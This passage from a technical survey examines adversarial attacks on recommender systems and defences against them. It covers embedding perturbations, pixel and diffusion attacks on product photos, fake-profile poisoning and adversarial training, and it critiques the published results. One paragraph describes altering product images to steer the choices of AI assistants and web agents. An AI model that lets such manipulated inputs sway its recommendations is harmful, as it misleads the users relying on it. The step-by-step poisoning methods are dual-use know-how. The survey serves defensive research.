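The defence in the same paper is untargeted adversarial training with multimodal coordination (UAT-MC). The platform cannot know which item a seller will promote, so the training treats every item as a possible target. For each BPR triplet, it moves the image and text features of both items by one L2-scaled step that raises the BPR loss. It then updates the model to reduce the loss on both the clean and the altered features.

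"Coordination" refers to a problem Xian and colleagues found in attacks on several users at once. The users who most influence the change to the image features are often not the ones who most influence the change to the text. They measured the overlap between these two groups as the number of users in both divided by the number in at least one, and the average ranged from 0.26 to 0.58. To fix this, they add a term to the attack that favours image and text gradients pointing the same way. UAT is the same defence without this term.

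| Dataset and model | Hit ratio under PGD, no defence | UAT | UAT-MC | Recall@10 lost with UAT-MC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baby, VBPR | 4.111% | 2.450% | 1.544% | 5% |
| Baby, MMGCN | 3.399% | 0.515% | 0.519% | 17% |
| Sports, VBPR | 7.253% | 0.029% | 0.026% | 13% |
| Sports, MMGCN | 0.572% | 0.044% | 0.041% | 18% |
| Clothing, VBPR | 1.419% | 0.306% | 0.038% | 13% |
| Clothing, MMGCN | 9.035% | 0.035% | 0.032% | 8% |

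Adversarial training itself provides most of the protection and causes most of the loss in recall. Coordination made a large difference only for VBPR on Baby and Clothing. The stated purpose of coordination is to produce stronger attacks to train against, but adding the alignment term to an attack on an undefended model always raised the hit ratio by less than 4% in relative terms. Such a small increase seems unlikely to explain the drop in hit ratio on Clothing from 0.306% to 0.038%. The settings could be responsible, since Xian and colleagues searched ten weights for the adversarial loss and eleven for the alignment term.

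For MMGCN on Sports, the paper also gives two different figures for FGSM's relative gain against UAT-MC, 0.00% in the main table and 6.38% in the appendix. Both are far below the 1,024% gain without a defence. Because all these tests used the sigmoid loss, it would be more useful to attack the defended models with a different loss, such as a C&W-style margin between the promoted item and the K-th item, than to resolve this discrepancy.

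### Diffusion models and vision-language recommenders

Recent image attacks often still aim to raise an item's rank, but they replace pixel noise with other changes to the image. *AUV-Fusion* uses a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, to redraw the product photo with a change computed from users' tastes. It still attacks VBPR, DVBPR and AMR. None of its baselines is named PGD, but INSA and EXPA are iterated pixel attacks of the same family.

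AUV-Fusion put its target items in the top five for 2.05% of VBPR's users on Amazon Men when it had the interaction histories of 10% of users but no access to the victim model. INSA reached 0.12%, a tiny fraction of its result with insider access. AUV-Fusion still reached 0.82% without the injected change, so redrawing the photo may account for a good part of its effect.

Other studies target recommenders built on vision-language models, which process images and text together. *VENOMREC* (2026), an attack that poisons the training data, and *C3H* (Guan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) both use INSA and EXPA as baselines. *C3H* promotes an item by reordering and deleting words in its text and by cropping or brightening its photo, without querying the victim recommender. On the short-video dataset MicroLens, it raised the share of users who saw the item in their top 20 from 0 to 27.3% in the VIP5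 recommender, while INSA and EXPA each reached 16.6%.

Those baseline figures provide little information about pixel attacks. An attack that only adds random interactions scored 17.3%, more than either of them. All 15 baselines scored between 15.8% and 19.7%, although they work in very different ways. The test covered only nine items, chosen because the clean recommender did not show them prominently. Almost any disturbance might raise such items, so the experiment needs a control with a harmless edit, such as resaving the photo.

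Attackers can also mislead general-purpose assistants about products. In a case study in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking and the other models tested preferred a G-Shock to a cheaper watch. They all switched after the attacker altered the cheaper watch's photo to match a Rolex Submariner's embedding. This is EXPA's objective with the Rolex as the hook, though one pair of watches is not enough to measure a success rate. *Cross-Modal Content Optimization for Steering Web Agent Preferences* (2025) replaces the hook image with words. It alters an item's thumbnail to bring it closer to a phrase such as "Best" followed by the item's category, and further from "Skip this". The attacker finds these phrases by testing them on Qwen-2.5VL-32B, an open model whose internal values are available.

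## Turning embedding gradients into clicks and fake profiles

Almost anyone can add to a recommender's interaction records, but only in whole clicks. A gradient describes a small change to a vector, so an attacker has to convert it into interactions. Researchers have done this by adding items to an existing user's history, which works immediately, and by creating fake accounts, which works only after the platform retrains its model.

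### Replacing a computed point with a real item

A sequential recommender predicts a user's next item from the ordered list of earlier ones. In *Black-Box Attacks on Sequential Recommenders via Data-Free Model Extraction*, Yue, He and colleagues (2021) promote a target item by using the gradient to choose a few other items and adding them to a user's history.

They start by copying the victim model. The attacker builds 5,000 invented histories, each from a random first item, by repeatedly adding one of the 100 items that the victim recommends next. The attacker then trains a copy, called a surrogate, to reproduce the victim's lists. On MovieLens 1M, the surrogate of a model called NARM shared an average of 7.5 of its top 10 items with the original. The attacker uses the surrogate to choose each added item:

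1. Append the target item to the history as a placeholder.
2. Compute the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, with the target as the correct next item, and move every coordinate of the placeholder's embedding by ε = 1 in the direction that lowers the loss.
3. Find the ten items whose embeddings point most nearly in the same direction as the result (the highest cosine similarity).
4. Try each of them in place of the placeholder and keep the one that gives the target the highest score.

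Step 2 is the original FGSM, which uses the sign of the gradient. The resulting point is rarely the embedding of a real item, and the item that replaces it can be far away. Suppose the target's embedding is (1, 2) and the step moves the placeholder to (2, 3). Item A, at (0.2, 0.3), points in exactly the same direction as the computed point, while item B, at (3, 3), has a cosine similarity of 0.98 to it. If the model represents a user by the sum of the embeddings in the history, the computed point would add 8 to the target's score, A would add 0.8 and B would add 9. Choosing by cosine similarity alone would therefore select A, even though B raises the score far more. Step 4 corrects such mistakes, but only among the ten candidates. Yue and colleagues assume that the best item lies close to the target, and they do not report how far the chosen items are from the computed points.

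This attack requires writing to other people's histories, because clicks in the attacker's own account change only the attacker's own recommendations. Yue and colleagues assume malware on the users' devices. Huang and colleagues consider such attacks hard to carry out on a large scale, because the attacks rely on tricks such as a malicious web page that makes a visitor's browser send false clicks to a shop.

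### Whether the added items look suspicious

In *A Cognitive Distribution and Behavior-Consistent Framework for Black-Box Attacks on Recommender Systems*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that choosing items by embedding proximity alone produces odd histories that a platform can easily detect, such as one where a smart speaker is added to promote running headphones. They also score each candidate by how often it occurs with the target in historical logs, and choose by a weighted sum of the two scores. However, their attacker is supposed to have no training data. A shop's public "bought together" lists might be a substitute for the logs.

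They also trained the surrogate differently, giving more weight to the top of the victim's lists. They tested the attack on the same three datasets and three models as Yue and colleagues. On MovieLens 1M, it raised the target's hit rate by about 2.4% over the best earlier attack. Most of the gain seems to come from the better surrogate. With BERT4Rec, the new surrogate alone raised the attack's success from 0.817 to 0.837, while the new item selection alone raised it to 0.819.

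The abstract claims a better evasion rate, but the paper reports no test against a detector. Its evidence comes from one MovieLens user, for whom it lists the 11 entries that each method added to promote *Montana*. Zhang and colleagues criticize the older method for adding *Montana* three times. Their own list includes three films twice, including *Montana*, so it has only eight different titles, compared with nine in the older method's list. Their argument is plausible, but confirming it would require testing a platform's detector on many histories of both kinds.

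### Relaxing clicks, optimizing them and rounding

A fake account's profile is a row of zeros and ones, with a 1 for each item clicked. With 100 accounts and 300 items, there are 2³⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible combinations, far too many to try. Attackers usually treat the entries as continuous numbers, improve them with gradient steps, and convert them back to zeros and ones.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering*, picked each fake user's items at random and optimized only the star ratings, clipping them to the allowed range. Fang, Gong and Liu (2020), in *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems*, also let the optimization choose the items. They allowed any rating between 0 and the maximum and added a penalty that kept most ratings small. They then gave each fake user the items with the largest ratings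 and rounded those ratings to whole numbers.

For clicks, Tang, Wen and Wang (2020), in *Revisiting Adversarially Learned Injection Attacks Against Recommender Systems*, repeat four steps:

1. Train a surrogate on the real data and the current fake profiles.
2. Compute a loss that is low when the target item scores above the others for real users.
3. Compute the gradient of this loss with respect to every entry in the fake profiles.
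4. Take a gradient step, then set each entry to 1 if it is at least 0.2 and to 0 otherwise.

They call this projected gradient descent, and step 4 is the projection. The allowed region here consists of separate points, so rounding can erase a small step, whereas the continuous region in an image attack leaves small steps intact. If the gradient raises an entry from 0 to 0.15 in every round, the algorithm as printed resets it to 0 each time and never adds the click. Two such steps would be enough to add it if the attacker kept the continuous values and rounded only at the end.

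Step 3 is difficult because a fake click affects real users' scores only through training. Suppose one training step adds 0.1 · x · (1, 2) to the target's embedding, where x is the fake click and (1, 2) is the fake user's embedding. For a real user with the embedding (2, 1), raising x from 0 to 1 increases the target's score by 0.4. But if we treat the trained embedding as fixed, the score doesn't depend on x and the gradient is zero. According to Tang and colleagues, earlier attacks left out the effect of fake data on the trained parameters, and obtained a gradient only because their models also used the fake data directly in predictions.

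To compute the exact gradient, the attacker must store the model's parameters after every training step and work backwards through all of them. Tang and colleagues tested a shortcut that goes back through only some of the steps, using synthetic data with 900 real users, 100 fake users and 300 items. Going back through all 100 steps put the target item in the top ten for 56.8% of real users, compared with 36.8% when going back through about 5% of the steps. When the surrogate was an autoencoder, however, the exact gradient did not give the strongest attack. They suspect that some noise helps the search avoid poor solutions.

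They also attacked a version of Gowalla with 13,100 users, using 131 fake accounts and five target places at a time. For popular places, the share of users with at least one target in their top 50 rose from 10.1% to 14.1% when the victim was WRMF, the matrix factorization model that also served as the surrogate. For neural collaborative filtering, it rose only from 11.8% to 12.5%.

Whether unpopular items are harder to promote depends on whether gains are measured in percentage points or relative to the starting hit ratio. For the least popular half of places, WRMF's hit ratio rose from 0.05% to 1.83%. This gain is smaller in percentage points than the gain for popular places, but it is a 37-fold increase, compared with 1.4-fold for popular places. Tang and colleagues conclude that unpopular items are harder to promote, while Yue and colleagues, who compare relative gains, conclude that fake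 profiles help unpopular items the most.

### Sharpness-Aware Poisoning

The attacker rarely knows which model the platform will train on the fake profiles. In *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning*, Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to make the profiles less dependent on the surrogate. Before each update of the profiles, they move the surrogate's parameters a distance ε in the direction that weakens the attack most, then compute the gradient for the profiles at that point. This is the same L2-scaled step that He and colleagues applied to embeddings, used here to find weaknesses in the attack itself. It adds one gradient computation per round.

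The method, SharpAP, can be added to existing attacks. Xie and colleagues tested it on three datasets and five victim models, with fake accounts numbering 1% of real users and WRMF as the surrogate. The table gives results for MovieLens 1M when SharpAP is added to the attack by Tang and colleagues. The hit ratio is the share of users with at least one of five target films in their top 20, averaged over ten runs. The last three models in the table are graph networks.

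| Victim model | No attack | Tang and colleagues | With SharpAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRMF | 6.14% | 7.43% | 7.83% |
| BPR-MF | 2.94% | 3.33% | 4.34% |
| LightGCN | 4.17% | 4.91% | 6.42% |
| SGL | 1.71% | 1.96% | 2.29% |
| SimGCL | 1.52% | 2.03% | 2.34% |

Xie and colleagues report that SharpAP gains 48% on BPR-MF and 27% on WRMF compared with no attack. Compared with the attack that SharpAP extends, the gains are 30% and 5%. The 5% gain on WRMF is no larger than the variation between runs, while the 30% gain on BPR-MF is about three times that variation. This pattern fits the method's purpose, which is to improve attacks on models other than the surrogate.

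Their theoretical explanation is weaker. It assumes that the victim's parameters lie within ε = 0.05 of the surrogate's. If this limits all the parameters together, as the formula implies, a typical MovieLens embedding can differ between the two models by about 0.0005. Separately trained models differ by far more. For example, rotating all of a matrix factorization model's embeddings together leaves every score unchanged but can move each vector a long way.

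A second experiment, with LightGCN as the surrogate, appears to contain errors. The SharpAP results for WRMF and BPR-MF are identical to those in the table, 7.83% and 4.34%, although a different surrogate should produce different fake profiles. SimGCL's hit ratio without an attack is 2.42% instead of 1.52%, but the choice of surrogate cannot affect an unattacked model.

### How many accounts an attacker needs

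The gains are small compared with the number of fake accounts. Amazon-book has 52,643 users, so 1% is about 526 fake accounts. Adding SharpAP to the attack by Tang and colleagues raised the hit ratio on BPR-MF from 0.116% to 0.140%, or about 13 more users. On the other four victim models, the gain was 16 to 38 users.

Mao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *IndirectAD*, point out that 1% of a platform with a million users is 10,000 accounts, and that many sites limit registrations from one device or address. They reran the attack by Tang and colleagues with fake accounts equal to 0.1% and 0.05% of users, and the hit ratios stayed close to those without an attack. Their own method picks a "trigger" item that is easier to promote than the target and puts both in the fake profiles so that the model learns to associate them. With ten fake accounts on a dataset of Amazon books and WRMF as the recommender,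 this method put the target in the top 20 for 1.14% of the targeted users, while the older attack did so for none. The percentages for this dataset are all multiples of 1/1,050, so 1.14% probably means 12 people.

On MovieLens 1M, three fake accounts raised WRMF's hit ratio from 5.36% to 6.51%. But Mao and colleagues also report 5.82% for WRMF without an attack, so part of that increase may be due to chance.

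### How well embedding damage predicts damage from clicks

An attacker who can edit embeddings directly can move an item's embedding by ε in any direction. Fake accounts can move it only by changing what the model learns, and the real users' data limits that change. Suppose embeddings have one coordinate, 100 users all have the embedding 1, and 10 of them clicked an item. If the model fits the clicks by least squares with the user embeddings fixed, the item's embedding is 10/100, or 0.1. Adding 0.1 to it directly doubles the item's score for every user. One fake account with the same embedding as the real users that clicks the item raises the item's embedding only to 11/101, or 0.109, and doubling the score takes 13 such accounts. However, retraining can move some embeddings by more than ε, so the effect of a direct edit is not an upper limit on what fake accounts can do.

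The two kinds of attack also do different damage. The perturbations of He and colleagues make recommendations worse for everyone, while the fake profiles in the experiment on invented data promoted the target but hardly changed the model's accuracy. A large loss of nDCG under an embedding attack therefore doesn't show that fake accounts could easily promote a product.

The closest thing to a direct comparison is in the paper by Yue and colleagues, who also tested fake profiles. Their profiles alternate between target items and items that the surrogate considers unlikely neighbours, so that the retrained model learns to recommend the targets after almost anything. Adding clicks to a user's history is closer to a free perturbation, because it changes the inputs of a fixed model. The table gives the nDCG@10 of moderately popular target items on NARM:

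| Dataset | Before | Clicks added to users' histories | Fake profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 1M | 0.037 | 0.902 | 0.053 |
| Steam (games) | 0.012 | 0.341 | 0.026 |
| Beauty (Amazon) | 0.023 | 0.106 | 0.217 |

Added clicks affected NARM most on MovieLens and least on Beauty. Fake profiles did little on MovieLens and had their largest effect on Beauty. The comparison is uneven because the added clicks promote one item to a user whose history the attacker knows, while the fake profiles promote 25 items to everyone. Fake profiles may have worked best on Beauty because its items average only about seven interactions each, which a few hundred fake profiles can easily outweigh. The scores also overstate how high the targets would rank for real users, because each target competes with only 100 randomly chosen items. A film ranked 20th among all 3,416 would come first in such a sample more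 than half the time.

Gradients help an attacker choose interactions. In the experiments by Xie and colleagues on MovieLens, fake users with random clicks raised BPR-MF's hit ratio from 2.94% to 2.96%, while profiles optimized with Tang and colleagues' method raised it to 3.33%. But the profiles don't have to exploit fragile embeddings to work. For popular places on Gowalla, Tang and colleagues measured the largest gain on ItemCF, from 15.0% to 25.5%. ItemCF has no embeddings and recommends items that share users with those in the user's history, so the profiles must have worked there through co-occurrence.

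None of these papers applies both a free embedding perturbation and fake profiles to the same model. An experimenter could perturb the embeddings of a trained BPR-MF model to promote one item, then restore the original parameters, add fake profiles promoting the same item and continue training. A control run without the fake profiles would show how much the extra training alone changes the rankings. Repeating this for models that differ in sensitivity to the perturbation would show whether the more sensitive ones are also easier to manipulate with fake profiles.

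## Adversarial training and which attacks it stops

Adversarial training runs the attack during training, so the model learns from both perturbed and clean examples. Xiangnan He and colleagues applied it to recommenders as adversarial personalized ranking (APR), in the same paper as the one-step attack. Many later defences keep APR's method but change where the perturbation is added or how large it is.

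### How APR trains a model

APR minimizes the sum of two losses:

L_BPR(Θ) + λ · L_BPR(Θ + Δ)

Here Θ stands for all the embeddings, and Δ is the change that raises the BPR loss most while moving each embedding by at most ε. The weight λ sets how much the attacked copy counts. Because the worst Δ depends on Θ, APR computes the two in turn:

1. Train BPR-MF in the ordinary way until it has nearly converged.
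2. Draw a batch of triplets and compute the one-step attack on their embeddings.
3. Treat these changes as constants and take a gradient step that reduces both losses.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the model converges or accuracy on validation data starts to fall.

He and colleagues begin with ordinary training because they expect perturbations to help only once a model has started to overfit.

In the running example, the one-step attack with ε = 0.5 lowers the margin from 1.0 to −1.04. The clean triplet has a weight of 1 − σ(1) = 0.27 in the gradient and the attacked copy 0.74, so most of the update comes from the attacked copy. After one APR step with λ = 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, the margin is 1.84, and a new attack lowers it to −0.31. An ordinary BPR step at the same learning rate gives a margin of 1.28, or −0.81 under attack. Some of APR's advantage comes from taking a larger step,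 since it adds a second loss to the first.

### Accuracy and robustness after APR

He and colleagues trained BPR-MF for 1,000 rounds, then continued with either BPR or APR, using ε = 0.5 and λ = 1 for APR. Further BPR training improved accuracy little. On Yelp, APR raised the best hit ratio at 100 from 0.172 to 0.188 and nDCG@100 from 0.042 to 0.047. Across the three datasets, it raised accuracy by an average of 11.2%. The resulting model, AMF, was more accurate with 32-dimensional embeddings than BPR-MF with 64-dimensional ones.

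Accuracy depended much more on ε than on λ. It dropped sharply when ε rose above 1 but hardly changed for λ between 1 and 1,000.

They then repeated the one-step attack on AMF. On Gowalla, the loss of nDCG shrank from 26.3% for BPR-MF to 2.9% for AMF at ε = 0.5, and from 78.0% to 29.2% at ε = 2. The table gives AMF's loss and, in brackets, the share of BPR-MF's loss that APR prevented:

| Budget | Gowalla | Pinterest | Yelp |
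|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.5 | 2.9% (89%) | 2.6% (73%) | 4.7% (79%) |
| ε = 1 | 13.2% (75%) | 7.2% (71%) | 12.5% (71%) |
| ε = 2 | 29.2% (63%) | 23.4% (58%) | 31.0% (51%) |

APR prevented more than half of the damage even at four times the budget used in training, so the protection extends to larger perturbations of the same kind. The table doesn't include any other kind of attack.

### Longer embeddings make a fixed ε smaller

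APR also makes the embeddings longer, which complicates the comparison. He et al. explained that the embeddings grow because the perturbations have a fixed length and so have less effect on longer embeddings.

Making every embedding s times as long has roughly the same effect as dividing ε by s, so we can estimate how much longer BPR-MF's embeddings would need to be to match AMF's robustness. On Gowalla, AMF loses 29.2% at ε = 2, and BPR-MF loses 26.3% at ε = 0.5. By interpolation, BPR-MF would lose 29.2% at about ε = 0.55, so it would match AMF's result at ε = 2 if its embeddings were 3.6 times as long. The factor is about 2.8 for Yelp and 2.1 for Pinterest.

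The paper plots the norms of the embedding matrices for Yelp and Gowalla but does not give their values. The axes run from 600 to 1,800 for Yelp and from 500 to 2,500 for Gowalla. Growth by factors of 2.8 and 3.6 would fit on these graphs, so larger norms could explain a large part of the robustness. The actual ratio between the two models may be much smaller, however.

He et al. reply that scaling up the parameters is a trivial solution that would not improve accuracy on new data. Since APR did improve accuracy, it must have changed the embeddings in a more useful way besides any scaling. Even so, the gain in accuracy could come from better embedding directions while much of the gain in robustness comes from longer embeddings.

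*Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Free* bounds the expected loss on new data by the training loss under the worst perturbation plus a term that increases with ‖Θ‖²/ε². This bound has the same trade-off, because longer embeddings can reduce the first part while increasing the second. A low loss under attack is therefore weak evidence of accuracy on new data unless we also know the embeddings' lengths.

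A simple test would be to shrink AMF's user and item embeddings to the same average lengths as BPR-MF's, which would not change AMF's rankings, and then repeat the attack. If AMF's loss at ε = 0.5 on Gowalla rose from 2.9% towards 26.3%, its longer embeddings would account for most of its robustness. If the loss stayed near 2.9%, the robustness would not be due to embedding length.

A second test, which needs no rescaling, compares adversarial changes with random noise. The experimenter would find the size of each kind of change that lowers each model's nDCG by 10%. Lengthening all the embeddings raises both sizes by about the same factor, so the ratio of the random size to the adversarial size stays roughly constant. A lower ratio for AMF would show that its worst directions had become less harmful relative to random ones.

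### AMR: perturbing image features

Tang, Du and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Training Towards Robust Multimedia Recommender System*, applied the same idea to a slightly simplified VBPR, with the score

s_ui = p_u · (q_i + E f_i)

Their method, adversarial multimedia recommendation (AMR), moves the feature vector f_i a distance ε in the direction that raises the BPR loss, then trains the model on both the clean and altered features. They also tried the sign step and found it less effective.

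AMR perturbs image features rather than pixels because training against pixel changes would mean updating the image network along with the recommender. That would take far more computation and risk overfitting, since interaction data is sparse. Even with features, one round of AMR took about three times as long as one round of VBPR.

AMR improved accuracy most for items with no interactions, which the model can judge only by their images. On a Pinterest sample with 3,226 users, the hit ratio at 10 rose by 74% over VBPR for these cold items and by 6.2% for the others. The table gives the loss of nDCG@10 under the one-step attack on features, for VBPR and then for AMR:

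| Dataset | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinterest | 4.2%, 2.6% | 11.9%, 6.2% | 31.8%, 18.4% |
| Amazon, women's products | 8.7%, 1.4% | 30.4%, 5.3% | 67.7%, 20.2% |

Larger embedding norms cannot explain these results as they might for APR. The image network fixes the features, so ε is the same relative change for both models, and multiplying all the scores by a constant would multiply the attack's effect by the same constant. AMR could still become robust by relying less on the image, for example by making E smaller relative to q_i, but that should have worsened its recommendations of cold items, which instead improved.

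The difference between the datasets may come from the perturbation size, ε, used in training. The most accurate AMR models used ε = 0.1 on Pinterest and ε = 1 on Amazon. If Tang and colleagues tested these same models, every attack on Amazon was at most a fifth of the size used in training on that dataset, while the largest attack on Pinterest was twice the size used in training there.

The AMR paper's opening example uses FGSM to change pixels, but its robustness table covers only direct changes to features. When other researchers attacked AMR by altering product photos, as described in the sections on product images, it was often no safer than VBPR.

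### More popular items in the lists

APR's gain in accuracy has a cost that hit ratio and nDCG do not measure. *Understanding the Effects of Adversarial Personalized Ranking Optimization Method on Recommendation Quality* compares BPR-MF and AMF on top-50 lists from two datasets, MovieLens 100K and a set of Amazon ratings by 3,915 users of 2,549 items. In the table, long-tail items are the least popular 80% of the catalogue:

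| Amazon data | BPR-MF | AMF |
|---|---|---|
| nDCG@50 | 0.0656 | 0.0687 |
| Share of the catalogue recommended to anyone | 99.4% | 90.6% |
| Share of long-tail items in the lists | 35.4% | 28.3% |
| Average number of interactions per recommended item | 106.6 | 131.3 |

On MovieLens, nDCG rose by 3.2%, while the average popularity of recommended films rose by only 0.4%.

This happens because of how BPR samples its triplets. On Amazon, the most popular fifth of items receives 57% of the interactions, so the chosen item comes from this group in 57% of triplets. BPR picks the unchosen item uniformly, so it comes from the same group in only about 20%. Training therefore raises the scores of popular items far more often than it lowers them.

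In ordinary BPR, this imbalance fades. After a few rounds, the gradient weight 1 − σ(m) is below 0.01 for more than 85% of the Amazon triplets, and the model barely changes. In APR, fewer than 10% of the attacked copies have a weight below 0.1 even after 100 rounds, so the advantage of popular items continues to grow.

### Adversarial training without the attack

APR computes a second gradient for every batch, which roughly doubles the training time. *Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Free* proposes SharpCF, a substitute that needs less computation. It starts from the observation that APR tends to reach flat minima, where the loss stays low near the trained parameters. A series of approximations then yields a simple penalty on the squared difference between each recorded user-item pair's current preference score and its score three rounds earlier. The penalty discourages rapid changes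 during training and needs no perturbation.

On Amazon-Book, the largest of four datasets, one round took 128 seconds with BPR, 230 with APR and 129 with SharpCF. SharpCF was the most accurate on all four datasets, improving on BPR by an average of 18.1% and on APR by 6.8%.

The speed and accuracy results are clear, but the paper does not attack any of its models. Its evidence for flatness comes from moving the parameters in a random direction and plotting the loss. This is a weak test of robustness, since random changes hardly affect BPR-MF either.

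The paper also finds that APR and SharpCF do well on items with fewer than 100 interactions. Items in this version of Gowalla average only 25 interactions, so the group includes most of the catalogue, not just rare items, and the result does not necessarily contradict the findings on popularity.

### Does it protect against fake profiles?

He and colleagues called research on fake accounts "orthogonal" to their own and never claimed that APR would stop such accounts. Later papers nevertheless use APR as a defence against poisoning, reasoning that fake profiles cause harm by changing the learned embeddings, so a model that tolerates changed embeddings should also tolerate fake profiles.

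Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the Shortest Plank*, tested this and proposed vulnerability-aware adversarial training (VAT). Much the same group's other 2024 paper introduced PamaCF, the method with a separate budget for each user. Both papers use the same victims and report the same baselines, so their results fit in one table. In each experiment, fake accounts equal to 1% of users promote five items that no user had in the top 50 before the attack. The values are the percentage of users who have a target item in their top 50 afterwards, averaged over the targets:

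| Dataset and training | Random clicks | Popular items added | Huang and colleagues' attack | Tang, Wen and Wang's attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowalla, ordinary | 0.148 | 0.120 | 0.201 | 0.246 |
| Gowalla, APR | 0.201 | 0.184 | 0.034 | 0.261 |
| Gowalla, SharpCF | 0.204 | 0.169 | 0.303 | 0.350 |
| Gowalla, VAT | 0.121 | 0.101 | 0.028 | 0.103 |
| Gowalla, PamaCF | 0.070 | 0.064 | 0.021 | 0.079 |
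| Yelp, ordinary | 0.035 | 0.073 | 0.223 | 0.153 |
| Yelp, APR | 0.012 | 0.057 | 0.185 | 0.098 |
| Yelp, SharpCF | 0.034 | 0.072 | 0.226 | 0.152 |
| Yelp, VAT | 0.010 | 0.040 | 0.142 | 0.090 |
| Yelp, PamaCF | 0.010 | 0.028 | 0.135 | 0.045 |

Zhang and colleagues' results for APR and SharpCF do not support their claim that adversarial training gives a stable defence against various attacks. On Gowalla, APR stopped most of one attack, but the average success of the other three rose. Those rises are small compared with the variation between runs, so APR may have had no effect on those three attacks. SharpCF's smoother training improves accuracy, but it raised the success of all four attacks on Gowalla and made no difference to them on Yelp.

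APR worked better with LightGCN, a graph network, than with matrix factorization. It reduced the average success of all four attacks on both datasets, though on Gowalla the success of Tang, Wen and Wang's attack fell only from 0.718% to 0.655%.

VAT and PamaCF lowered the average in every column, but the numbers of people are small. Gowalla has 29,858 users here, so 0.246% is about 73 people per target item, reached with roughly 300 fake accounts. VAT reduces this to about 31 and PamaCF to about 24.

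Testing on unpopular targets may make these defences look more effective than they are. If adversarial training shifts recommendations towards popular items, it will keep an unpopular target out of the lists even if the model is just as vulnerable to learning false associations. VAT also did better than the other defences when the attackers promoted popular items on Gowalla, which partly addresses this concern. Comparing the target with equally popular items that no fake account had clicked would address it more fully.

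### Why users might need different budgets

VAT and PamaCF both replace the shared ε with a budget for each user, but for different reasons. VAT gives more protection to users who seem more exposed. In an experiment with LightGCN on Gowalla, Zhang and colleagues found that fake profiles affected users with a low training loss more often than users with a high one. They reason that when a model closely fits a user's history, it also learns the false links that fake profiles create between that history and the target.

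The formula in the VAT paper does not match this reasoning. It sets a user's budget to

ρ · σ( ((L_u − L̄) / L̄)^−1 )

where L_u is the user's loss, L̄ is the average loss and ρ is the maximum budget. A well-fitted user with half the average loss gets σ(−2), or 12% of the maximum. A poorly fitted user with one and a half times the average loss gets σ(2), or 88%. This is the reverse of the stated aim. A missing minus sign could explain it, and the released code may be correct. If the code follows the printed formula, VAT's good results need another explanation.

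PamaCF gives larger perturbations to users with longer embeddings, for the reason given earlier. Zhang and colleagues proved that a round of adversarial training leaves a lower error than a round of ordinary training, whether the data is clean or poisoned.

But this comparison does not isolate the perturbation. With λ = 1 and almost no perturbation, the adversarial loss is just twice the ordinary loss, which has the same effect as doubling the learning rate. The theorem still applies in this case. In the bounds on how much the error falls, the relevant factor is

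(1 + λ) / (1 − ηλε/‖p_u‖)

where η is the learning rate. Suppose η is 0.01, λ is 1, ε is 0.5 and the user's embedding has a length of 2. The numerator doubles the factor, while the perturbation raises it by only another 0.25%. A comparison with ordinary training at twice the learning rate would show what the perturbation itself contributes.

The reported gains in accuracy also depend on weak baselines. VAT improves the hit ratio at 20 by an average of 12.4% over matrix factorization, and PamaCF improves it by 13.8%. On Gowalla, the undefended model they are both compared with has a recall at 20 of 11.4%, which PamaCF raises to 13.5%. The SharpCF paper reports 16.7% for ordinary BPR on a dataset with the same numbers of users, items and interactions. The training and test splits may differ, but a gap this large suggests that better tuning could improve the undefended model more than either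 defence did.

UAT-MC, the 2026 defence for images and text described in the section on raising an item's rank, is a more recent method of the same kind.

### Cleaning images and filtering accounts

A platform can also try to remove the perturbation before it reaches the recommender. For images, this means passing each upload through a filter or a network that reconstructs a clean version, and then extracting the features. *Securing Visually-Aware Recommender Systems* combines this kind of reconstruction with a detector for altered photos. Results for simple filters are mixed. JPEG compression did little against Liu and Larson's insider attack, but a simulated video platform removed nearly all of a pixel attack. An attacker who knows the filter can account for it when computing the gradient, so a fair test has to include such an attacker.

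For interaction records, the equivalent is to remove suspicious clicks or accounts. The VAT paper tests a denoising method that discards interactions between users and items with dissimilar embeddings. With LightGCN on Yelp, it cut the success rate of random fake profiles from 0.38% to 0.06%. But the success rate rose from 0.45% to 3.94% under Huang and colleagues' attack, and from 1.76% to 5.97% under Tang, Wen and Wang's. These attacks optimize their fake profiles, whose embeddings may be closer to those of the items they click than many real users' embeddings are.

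GraphRfi, a detector that learns from labelled examples of fake accounts, had a similar weakness. Zhang and colleagues trained it on random fake profiles. With LightGCN on Gowalla, it reduced the success of that attack from 0.23% to 0.10%, but the success of an attack whose fake accounts clicked popular items rose from 0.64% to 0.71%.

### Testing with a stronger attack than the training used

An experimenter should test a defence with attacks stronger than the one it was trained on. The one-step attack is a poor final test for APR because APR's training specifically lowers the loss at the points that this attack reaches. In the worked example, one APR update raised the attacked margin from −1.04 to −0.31, but the most damaging change within the same L2 budget still takes it to −0.53. AMF's heavy losses under the iterated attacks of Anelli and colleagues also support testing with stronger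 attacks, although those attacks probably had a larger budget too.

A stronger test of an embedding defence would still limit the perturbation's L2 norm, but would take many steps from several random starts and record the worst result for each model. It would also raise the limit above the one used in training, as He and colleagues did, until the defended model failed too. Repeating the test with a second loss, such as the margin between a promoted item and the K-th item in each list, would show whether the defence works only against attacks that use the BPR loss.

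Defences against fake profiles need to be tested against an attacker who knows about the defence and optimizes the profiles against it. Zhang and colleagues ran one such test, adapting Huang and colleagues' attack to VAT on Gowalla. The adapted attack reached 0.033% of users, compared with 0.028% for the original and 0.201% without a defence. They did not adapt Tang, Wen and Wang's attack because, they say, it depends too closely on the loss function. That attack was the most successful of the four against the undefended matrix factorization model on Gowalla. With VAT in place, it reached more than three times as many users as the attack they did adapt.
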